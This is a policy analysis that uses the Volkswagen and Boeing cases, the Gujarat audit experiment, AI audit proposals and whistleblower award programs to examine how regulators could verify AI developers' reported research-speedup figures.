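In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion, including $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. Only the remaining $243.6 million was a criminal penalty, equal to Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. The sentencing guidelines allowed a penalty twice as high.

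If a penalty only equals what a company saved through deception, the company is no worse off when caught than if it had told the truth, and better off when it isn't caught. Boeing's deception was expensive because the crashes left it with airlines and bereaved families to compensate. A developer that understated its research speedup might owe no such compensation, so the penalty alone would have to deter it.

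Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged. He argued that he was a scapegoat for much wider failures at the company, and in March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth acquitted him of wire fraud. Even a full admission signed by an executive on the company's behalf, as Boeing's was, doesn't oblige a jury to convict an employee.

The company's own case went on for years:

- **May 2024.** The Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up a proper program to prevent and detect fraud.
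- **July 2024.** Boeing agreed to plead guilty.
- **December 2024.** Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement, partly because it would have let Boeing veto the government's choice of an independent monitor.
- **May 2025.** The Justice Department agreed not to prosecute. Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant, according to Fortune (2025).
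- **November 2025.** O'Connor dismissed the case at the government's request.

O'Connor disagreed with the dismissal. He wrote in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025) that the new deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". Prosecutors had cited Forkner's acquittal as evidence that they might lose at trial. O'Connor called this concern "unserious" because they had a signed confession from Boeing. But he concluded that a judge could not refuse a dismissal just because he thought it was a bad decision. Some of the victims' families appealed, but a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on March 31, 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026).

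### The two cases compared

| | Volkswagen | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator wrongly believed | The cars met the NOx limit in normal driving | MCAS worked only in a rare high-speed turn |
| Whether the regulator could have checked | Yes, by measuring a car on the road | Yes, by flying a simulator at low speed |
| Who inside knew | Engineers and several heads of department | Engineers knew of the change; by Boeing's account, two pilots hid it from the training group |
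| What exposed it | A university study, followed by regulators' questions | A fatal crash |
| Time until the regulator learned | Almost 9 years after supervisors approved the software | Almost 2 years after the concealment began |
| Outcome for the company | Guilty plea to three felonies | Charge dismissed |
| Individuals sentenced to prison without suspension | Two in the United States, two in Germany | None |

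The regulators could have run tests that exposed both deceptions, but didn't think to do so. Forkner accidentally discovered the expanded MCAS in an ordinary simulator session, and the training group could presumably have found it too by asking for a low-speed demonstration. It had no reason to ask, because Boeing had told it that MCAS didn't activate at those speeds. CARB's laboratory tested Volkswagens under the only conditions in which their emissions were low.

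Volkswagen was also caught partly by luck, because the ICCT happened to pick two of its cars for a study meant to praise diesel technology. The Volkswagen and Boeing cases were both eventually discovered, so we can't infer from them how many companies deceive their regulators and get away with it.

Prosecutors had much stronger evidence against Volkswagen's employees than against Boeing's Forkner. Volkswagen employees had designed software whose only purpose was to cheat, and an engineer who helped build it cooperated with prosecutors. The evidence against Forkner was mostly ambiguous messages about a change that other people had made, and other Boeing staff had told another part of the FAA about it. A case over an understated speedup would probably look more like Boeing's, because a developer can report a low number without building a device to cheat, and the evidence might be a few chat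 messages and a spreadsheet.

### Applying this to AI reports

Anyone with the right equipment can still measure a 2012 Volkswagen's exhaust on the road, but an investigator can't repeat the research a developer did last spring. That would require two teams of similar researchers, one with the AI models of that time and one without any, and neither team could know what the original researchers had found. The investigator has to rely on the company's records instead, and Volkswagen's employees deleted thousands of records when they expected trouble. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring developers to deposit a sealed copy of their survey answers, logs and calculations with an outside party each time they file, which the regulator would open only if it had grounds for suspicion.

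An inspector can measure some related things directly, such as how well a developer's models perform and how quickly they improve, which would be the closest equivalent to a road test. But the West Virginia study found emissions up to 35 times the limit, a gap far too large to blame on measurement error, whereas a false report of 1.5 in place of 2 would fall well within METR's range for Anthropic. A developer would also have excuses, such as a larger budget. Volkswagen's excuses worked for more than a year, even though CARB could check them by testing the cars.

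Volkswagen's software also shows that companies can cheat on predictable tests. Having every developer run the same task study on a date known in advance would make results easier to compare, but a developer that wanted to report a low speedup could give its staff a weaker model that week. The regulator should keep the method the same but choose some of the tasks and dates itself, at short notice. It should also compare the study's results with logs from ordinary weeks.

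The Boeing case suggests a different rule, because Boeing's 2015 briefing was accurate at first and became wrong only when the company changed the software. A developer might likewise report a speedup of 1.4 in July, give its researchers a much stronger model in August, and let the regulator rely on the old figure until the next report. The law should require the company to update the figure whenever it learns of a change large enough to matter, and to send the update to everyone who uses the figure. Sending it to everyone matters in California, where one office receives the developers' summaries and another can sue over them.

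Boeing admitted to deception that occurred mostly in conversations and emails, including a proposed edit to someone else's draft. A penalty that applied only to the signed report would not cover such statements.

Volkswagen's plea agreement also required the chief executive and finance chief to certify, at the end of its term, that the company had made all the disclosures it had promised. The agreement stated that this certificate would count as material under section 1001, the federal false-statement law. A company can agree to that in a settlement, but a regulator probably couldn't impose it on every company, because *Gaudin* leaves materiality to the jury.

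The comparison with AI fails in some ways. Volkswagen broke a numerical limit that everyone understood, while no law yet limits research speedup or even defines it. Volkswagen also had to sell the cars that contained the evidence to hundreds of thousands of people, any of whom could have lent one to a university for testing, whereas an AI developer can keep its strongest models inside the company. The first MAX crash happened about 16 months after the training group published its report, which didn't mention MCAS, but an understated speedup might never cause an accident that anyone could trace to it.

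The government also treated the two companies differently after learning that they had deceived a regulator. Volkswagen had to accept an independent monitor for three years and test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the deception. In a 2021 agreement, prosecutors decided that Boeing did not need a monitor and let it report on its own progress. Three years later they concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. A developer caught filing a false speedup figure should have to give outside evaluators continuing access to its records, because its own reporting has already proved unreliable.

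## Independent verification: pollution audits in Gujarat and audits of AI developers

An outside evaluator who wants a company's business next year has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the effect of this incentive in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For half of a group of polluting plants, they changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

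### The old system in Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat began requiring plants with high pollution potential to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired a private auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false readings could lose their certificate.

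But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were apparently reporting readings they had never taken.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates in chimney gas, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors had placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a reading probably attracted less attention than a suspiciously low one. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

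The same pattern in AI reports would be a cluster of speedup figures just below a legal threshold. But there are too few frontier developers for a cluster to show up, and a single figure just below the threshold would not prove misreporting.

### The experiment

The study covered 473 plants and ran through 2009 and 2010. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

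- They randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom it had to use.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

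Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly for plants in the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants responded to honest audits when they expected the regulator to act on the results. If an AI regulator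 does nothing with speedup figures, audits could make the figures more accurate without changing what developers do.

We can't tell which of the four changes caused the improvement, because every plant in the new system got all of them and the sample was too small to test them separately. The changes also depend on each other. An auditor with higher pay and no supervision could take the extra money without doing better audits, and one whom the plant could still replace would have a reason to stay lenient. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change helped. But it started at the same time for all the auditors in the new system, so this is weaker evidence than the main result.

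The researchers tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per plant. They warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the people repeating the measurements began colluding with the auditors.

### Assurance, materiality and accreditation

Auditors describe their confidence in a figure as a level of assurance. They give *reasonable* assurance on a company's annual accounts after testing enough evidence to state that the accounts are fair "in all material respects". They usually give *limited* assurance on quarterly accounts, after a cheaper review that consists mostly of questioning managers and comparing figures with earlier ones. In that case they state only that they found no sign of a material error.

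Neither level rules out fraud. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts in a year when it earned more from other services to Enron than from the audit.

The EU's carbon market requires power plants, factories and airlines to give up one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, so they save money if they underreport. Every year an independent verifier must check their emissions reports to a standard of reasonable assurance. The verifier normally treats errors as material above 5% of total emissions, or 2% for plants that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. The company must still correct smaller errors that the verifier points out. If it doesn't submit a satisfactory verified report, the authorities can estimate its emissions themselves, and they must err on the high side.

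Someone also has to check the verifiers. National accreditation bodies in the EU test their competence, watch them at work and can suspend them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, inspects the auditors of listed companies. In both systems, the company still hires and pays its own auditor. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market that worked differently.

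A percentage threshold suits tonnes of carbon better than research speedups. A developer that reported a speedup of 1.05 when the true figure was 1.10 would be less than 5% off, but it would have reported only half the gain from AI. METR's range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3, was too wide for an auditor to tell whether an estimate of 2 was within 5% of the truth. An AI regulator should apply the 5% threshold to things an auditor can count, such as hours worked and survey answers. It should also treat any error as material if it moves the estimate across a legal limit or the company's own risk threshold. Financial auditors do something similar when a small error turns a loss into a profit.

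### Illinois's audit requirement

Neither California nor New York requires independent audits of frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2028. A company that becomes a large developer after that date will have 90 days to comply.

The auditor must check compliance with the part of the act that covers safety frameworks, internal-use summaries and false statements. That part doesn't mention research speedup, but a thorough auditor checking for false statements would test any speedup figure the developer used to argue that its risk was low. A less thorough auditor might only confirm that the developer sent its summaries on time.

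The act forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the audit's results. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can pick another the next year if it dislikes the report. The audit clause doesn't require auditors to be accredited, limit how many years they can stay, or require anyone to repeat part of their work. Gujarat's old system required accreditation and limited auditors' terms, but it still produced false readings.

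The auditor has better access and can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes or copies. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must explain its methods, assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material departures from the act.

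Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. These officials can ask for access to the report, but even then the act lets the developer redact trade secrets. A developer would want to redact the evidence behind a speedup figure in particular. A separate clause exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests, which suggests lawmakers expected the state to hold some of them. Still, the act should give officials the full report.

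### Proposals for deeper audits

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits and develop standards for them, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI's main proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), defines four levels of assurance and gives very rough cost estimates.

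| Level | Time and access | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; access to models and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; interviews, sample logs, computing records | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; any system, process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
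| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several audit teams | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought level 2 would be possible by mid-2026 and level 3 perhaps by early 2027 with enough investment.

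A speedup figure needs at least a level 2 audit, because a level 1 auditor largely takes the company's word. A level 2 auditor should be able to catch a company that reports only its most convenient result. The proposed audits cover misuse, AI systems' unintended behavior, security and social harms, so a regulator would have to add research speed. The auditor would already be looking at much of the evidence, including computing records and models that only staff can use.

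To keep auditors independent, the paper suggests disclosing financial ties, standardizing contracts and imposing a waiting period before people move between auditing and the AI industry. It also proposes creating a body like the PCAOB to oversee auditors, and having auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

But the paper requires someone other than the developer to pay the auditor only at level 3 and above. Gujarat's results are a good reason to require this at lower levels too. Since nobody knows which of the four changes mattered most, an AI regulator should copy all of them: assign the auditor, pay the auditor from a fund that all developers contribute to, have a second team repeat part of the work, and reward accuracy.

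There are only a handful of AI developers and auditors, so a regulator assigning auditors at random would have few possible pairings. An auditor would also need months to learn how a developer's research works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex clients, so the regulator could assign an auditor to a developer for three years and then switch to another.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's reports

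METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on its own risks. In the first review, METR (2025) found that the company's redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked. In March 2026, METR (2026) read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it mostly presented the evidence clearly, but that its reasoning was weak in several places. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that spring with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents inside companies.

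The most relevant case is METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated R&D. The report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic wrote that none of them thought Opus 4.6 met the company's threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Five had initially answered differently. After contacting them, Anthropic said they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model.

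METR learned from the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate count was 15 below the threshold and one without a direct answer. One vote out of 16 didn't change the conclusion, but readers of the public report couldn't have found the mistake.

METR also read the survey questions. The lowest available answer was "less than a 50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so any pressure they felt would have lowered the survey's estimate of risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think the pressure was strong.

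METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Auditors of speedup figures should likewise judge separately whether a figure is reasonable and whether the company's records support it.

METR was less independent than a regulator's auditor should be, because its agreement with Anthropic let the company veto the review. Anthropic didn't use the veto and made no redactions. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact sensitive details but not block publication.

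Someone other than management could also order a review. For example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal oversight role at the company, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### A sample audit of one speedup figure

Financial auditors often check numbers that nobody can measure exactly, such as how much a bank will lose on its loans. They can test the bank's method, make their own estimate, or wait and compare the bank's estimate with its actual losses. Waiting won't reveal a developer's true speedup, but the other two approaches still work.

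A developer might report a speedup of 1.47 for July to September, calculated as in the earlier example. In that example, AI cut 40 days of coding to 8 and, according to the company, left the other 60 days of work unchanged.

The auditor begins with the raw logs instead of the company's spreadsheet. The arithmetic is right, but the spreadsheet leaves out an internal model that researchers started using in August. With that model included, coding was eight times as fast on average, so it took 5 days instead of 8. The speedup becomes 100/65, or 1.54.

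Next, the auditor picks 30 of the quarter's 200 projects at random, reads their histories, and finds that AI also helped researchers plan experiments and analyze results. The other work therefore took about 45 days instead of 60, which makes the total 50 days and the speedup 2. The auditor has to infer how long the work would have taken without AI, mostly from similar older projects, so the 45 days could easily be anything from 40 to 55, and the speedup anything from about 1.7 to 2.2.

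A random sample usually catches common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If researchers used the missing model in 40 of the 200 projects, a random sample of 30 would have less than a one in a thousand chance of missing all of them. If they used it in only four, that chance would be about 52%. The auditor should therefore also examine the projects that used the most computing power.

The auditor chooses which employees to interview and talks to them without their managers present. The auditor asks which models they used and what other estimates they have seen, because asking "Is 1.47 about right?" invites people to agree. One analyst mentions that the finance team uses a higher number.

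The auditor then asks for the planning documents and finds that the quarter's computing budget assumed a speedup of 1.9. The budget could also be wrong, but 1.9 is within the auditor's range, unlike 1.47.

| Step | What the auditor finds | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Check the arithmetic | Correct | 1.47 |
| Rebuild the figure from logs | One internal model missing | 1.54 |
| Sample 30 projects | AI also sped up other work | 1.7 to 2.2 |
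| Read planning documents | Budget used a higher figure | 1.9 |

The written conclusion might be:

> In our opinion, the reported speedup of 1.47 is materially too low. The company omitted an internal model and assumed that AI sped up only coding. The evidence supports a figure between about 1.7 and 2.2. The company assumed 1.9 in its computing budget for the same quarter. We found no evidence that the employees who prepared the report knew about the budget figure.

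The last sentence leaves the question of guilt to investigators but tells them where to look.

If the company had reported 1.9 instead, the auditor shouldn't cover everything with one clean opinion. They could give reasonable assurance that the logs were complete and the calculations correct, and limited assurance on the estimate, stating that they found nothing to suggest 1.9 is unreasonable.

A second team could then repeat six of the 30 project reviews, the same share as in Gujarat, without seeing the first team's numbers. Pollution can change between visits, but archived logs should stay the same. A large difference between the teams' numbers would therefore mean that they had judged the evidence differently or that someone had altered the logs.

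### Trade secrets, scarce auditors and missing standards

Developers will object that an auditor could learn how they train their models and later work for a rival. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers, using confidentiality agreements, secure rooms and separate teams. A speedup audit also needs less sensitive material than a security audit. The auditor has to know how researchers spent their time and which models they used, but rarely needs the models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model works).

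Even with these safeguards, an auditor can still remember a clever training method. Waiting periods between clients would help, though they would leave fewer auditors available. Illinois's rule allowing developers to forbid notes goes too far, because a second team needs those notes to check the first team's reasoning. The notes could stay on a locked computer at the company, with a sealed copy elsewhere.

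Finding enough auditors will be harder than paying them. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest company covered by Illinois's rule about 0.2% of its revenue. METR's October assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks. At that rate, auditing ten developers once a year would take about six full-time people, and auditing them every quarter would take about 24. That isn't many, but they would need to understand AI research well and turn down jobs at AI companies. AVERI was aiming for only 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. Regulators could ease the shortage by requiring a full audit once a year and a limited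 review in the other quarters, as in financial reporting.

The lack of standards is the strongest of the three objections. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has agreed on how to define research speedup or how to audit it. A regulator has to settle the definition and the baseline before an auditor can give a useful opinion on a developer's speedup figure.

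Until then, it could use what accountants call agreed-upon procedures. The regulator would write a list of checks, such as recalculating the figure from logs, listing every model researchers used and searching planning documents for other estimates. The auditor would carry them out and report the findings without giving an overall opinion. In the sample audit, these checks would have revealed the missing model and the 1.9 in the budget.

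## Whistleblower awards and lawsuits on the government's behalf

In the sample audit, an analyst told the auditor that the finance team used a higher speedup figure. If no auditor had asked, the analyst could have kept quiet or risked a well-paid job by going to the authorities. Some American laws offer people money to come forward. The best-known example is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 because suppliers were cheating the Union Army. It lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government and keep part of what the government recovers. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit, from a Latin phrase for someone who sues for the king as well as for himself.

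### How a qui tam suit works

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, divide a case into five steps:

1. The whistleblower files a complaint in a federal court. It stays under seal, so the company doesn't know about it.
2. The Justice Department investigates. The law gives it 60 days, but judges often grant extensions that add up to years.
3. The department decides whether to join the case.
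4. If it joins, it takes the lead. If it doesn't, the whistleblower can continue alone.
5. The case ends, with or without a settlement.

A company that loses the lawsuit owes three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower usually gets 15% to 25% of the recovery if the department joined the case and 25% to 30% if it didn't. If the government lost $10 million, the company would owe at least $30 million, and the whistleblower would get between $4.5 million and $9 million.

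### The link to government money

A developer that sends California a false speedup figure hasn't asked the federal government for money, so the False Claims Act doesn't cover the false figure. The act does cover companies that avoid paying money they owe the government, and a whistleblower might argue that a developer hiding a violation is avoiding a fine. A DuPont employee made this argument after accusing the chemical company of not reporting gas leaks to the Environmental Protection Agency. A federal appeals court rejected it in 2016, because a fine that nobody has imposed is not yet a debt.

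Federal contracts offer a better route. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the parents of a teenager who had died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic sued its owner. Most of the staff who treated her lacked the proper licenses, but the clinic had billed Medicaid as if they were qualified. According to WilmerHale's *False Claims Act Year in Review* (2017), the Supreme Court unanimously accepted a theory called implied certification in some circumstances. Under this theory, a bill can be false even if all its statements are true. The bill has to include a specific claim about the goods or services, and the company's failure to disclose that it broke an important rule has to make the bill misleading.

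Suppose a federal agency pays a developer $10 million a year for access to its models, under a contract that requires accurate reports on the developer's internal research. The developer reports a speedup of 1.3, although its managers believe the true figure is 1.8, and sends a monthly invoice for access "as specified in the contract". A whistleblower could argue that each invoice was a half-truth, because it cited the contract without disclosing that the developer had broken the reporting requirement.

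The whistleblower would still have to show that the broken rule was material to the agency's decision to pay, which the Court called a demanding test. If the agency kept paying after learning the truth, that would be strong evidence that the rule wasn't material. An agency that bought a coding assistant might well not care how fast the developer's own research was moving. The contract could help by making an accurate figure a condition of payment, but the Court said that such a label doesn't by itself make the rule material.

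The agency may also have lost nothing, since the models worked as promised. SuperValu won its case for a similar reason. If a court imposed only the penalty for each false claim, currently about $14,000 to $29,000, the developer would pay less than $350,000 for twelve invoices.

The False Claims Act is therefore a poor tool for checking speedup reports. Lawmakers who want to pay whistleblowers for exposing false ones would need to put an award in the AI law itself.

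### Record recoveries and a constitutional challenge

The act brings in a lot of money where it applies. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reported the highest yearly total in the act's history. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits that year, breaking the previous record of 980, and qui tam cases produced more than $5.3 billion of the total. Health care accounted for over $5.7 billion.

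The government may never collect some of this money. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes judgments on appeal, such as one for $1.6 billion against the drugmaker Janssen. This caveat matters most for whistleblowers who proceed without the government. Cases the government didn't join produced 43% of the qui tam total, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *DOJ False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record-Breaking $6.8 Billion in FY 2025*. That is about $2.3 billion, of which the Janssen judgment alone would make up roughly 70%.

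Opponents of qui tam suits argue that the Constitution doesn't let private people enforce federal law on the government's behalf. A Florida judge agreed in 2024, in a case brought by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor who had accused medical companies of exaggerating patients' illnesses to collect more from Medicare. The judge held that Zafirov was acting as a federal officer without a proper appointment.

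On September 1, 2026, a federal appeals court unanimously overturned that decision, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). The appeals court sent the case back to the Florida court to consider two other arguments: that only the president holds executive power, and that qui tam suits interfere with the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Four other appeals courts have upheld qui tam suits, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expected the suits to continue as before.

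The Supreme Court may still take up whether qui tam suits are constitutional. In 2023 Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that they occupy "something of a constitutional twilight zone", and two other justices agreed that the Court should consider the issue in a suitable case, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Janssen has raised the same constitutional arguments in its own appeal, as Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* notes. An AI law could avoid this constitutional risk by paying whistleblowers for tips and leaving lawsuits to the government.

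### Awards for tips to the SEC

The SEC already runs a whistleblower award program. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that a person qualifies by volunteering original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The award is 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects and comes from a fund financed by lawbreakers' payments.

The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal year 2025. The next year it made 65 awards totaling more than $158 million, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). The average award therefore rose from about $1.25 million to about $2.4 million.

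Several of the program's rules would need to change before an AI regulator could use them. For example, the program pays awards only when the fine is more than $1 million. California can impose at most $1 million for one violation, so a whistleblower who exposed a single violation would get nothing.

The SEC also denies awards to people who come forward only after the agency or certain other bodies have asked them about the matter. This rule encourages people to report early, but the analyst in the sample audit might lose an award under it by answering the auditor's question. An AI law could treat an employee's answer as voluntary if it reveals an estimate that the company had hidden from the auditor.

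Employees of publicly traded developers, such as Meta, can already use the SEC's whistleblower program if their company misleads investors. The program doesn't help much with a false figure in a confidential report to a state, because investors never see the report.

### Who exposes fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who first revealed it. Managers or directors revealed 64 of the cases, and outsiders or employees revealed the other 152.

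| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Journalists and other media | 20 | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| SEC | 10 | 7% |
| Others | 17 | 11% |

Most of these groups could do little about a confidential speedup report. Short sellers, analysts and journalists would never see it, which leaves regulators, auditors and employees.

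In health care, employees exposed 7 of 17 frauds (41%), compared with 19 of 135 (14%) in other industries. Health care companies collect a lot of government money, so their employees can often file qui tam suits. Dyck and colleagues take the difference as evidence that awards lead people to report fraud.

They also tested other explanations for the health care result. If awards mainly attracted weak claims, a larger share of shareholder suits in health care should have been weak, but 13 of the 30 in their original sample (43%) were weak, compared with 272 of 471 (58%) in other industries. Employees in regulated industries in general were no more likely than other employees to expose fraud. Companies with fewer layers of management had more employee whistleblowers, but this didn't account for the health care result.

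Even so, the comparison can't prove that awards caused the difference. Health care workers may notice fraud more easily, because a nurse who knows what treatment a patient received can spot a false bill. They may also feel a stronger duty to patients than a telephone company's employees feel to shareholders.

The numbers are also very small. The paper's list of employee whistleblowers includes seven health care companies but shows qui tam suits at only four. One executive, Donald McLendon, accounts for two of those suits. Without the four cases, employees would have exposed 3 of the 17 health care frauds, or 18%, close to the rate elsewhere. This difference fits the theory that awards matter, but it depends on the decisions of three people.

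Dey and colleagues have stronger evidence. They studied more than 5,000 qui tam suits from 1994 to 2012 and used three appeals court decisions that made suits more rewarding in some parts of the country but not others. Courts in the affected areas then received 6.9% more suits than the trend elsewhere would predict. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit, which suggests it took the new ones seriously, and it joined slightly more of them. Because different areas changed at different times, other causes are less likely to explain the result. But the study measured the effect of raising existing awards, so it doesn't show how AI researchers would respond to a new one.

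### Protection without awards

California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. The developer can't punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

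These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An analyst who estimates research speed for the finance team might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the analyst for reporting a suspected violation, but it doesn't require the developer to offer an anonymous reporting channel. SB 53 doesn't offer awards to whistleblowers.

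A dispute at OpenAI shows why the rule about contracts matters. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticize it, and had threatened to cancel their vested equity if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and said he had expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then released former employees from the promises.

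That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from talking to regulators and made them give up their rights to whistleblower awards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. An AI law that offers awards should void any agreement to give them up, since companies could otherwise remove the incentive with a clause in an exit contract.

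Federal protection for AI employees is still a proposal. Senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 and sent it to the Senate's health and labor committee. The bill would protect current and former employees who report violations of law or a company's failure to respond to substantial dangers from AI. Senator Coons's office argues in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements have a "chilling effect" on people who want to inform the government. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

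In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (July 2026), Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues pointed out two gaps in the bill that matter a good deal for speedup reports. The bill might not cover employees who report violations of state AI laws, and state agencies are the ones that receive developers' internal-use summaries. It also might not cover evaluators who test models under contract, who may know better than most employees whether a figure is plausible.

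Job protection may not be enough to get people to come forward. Sarbanes-Oxley strengthened protection for employees who report fraud, but Dyck and colleagues found that the share of exposed frauds brought to light by employees fell from 18% (21 of 114) before the act to 13% (5 of 38) after it. The drop could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of an increase. One reason may be that a law can more easily stop a company from firing a whistleblower than make it promote them or make a rival hire them.

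### The value of an award to an AI researcher

If an AI law used the SEC's award percentages but not its minimum for sanctions, a $1 million fine would produce an award of $100,000 to $300,000.

| Fine | Award at 10% | Award at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million: a first violation under the American state laws | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| $19 million: seven violations in New York at the highest count | $1.9 million | $5.7 million |
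| $220 million: Facebook's rate applied to $50 billion in revenue | $22 million | $66 million |
| $1.5 billion: the EU maximum for the same company | $150 million | $450 million |

The last two rows are hypothetical in another way too, since EU law doesn't require member states to pay whistleblowers.

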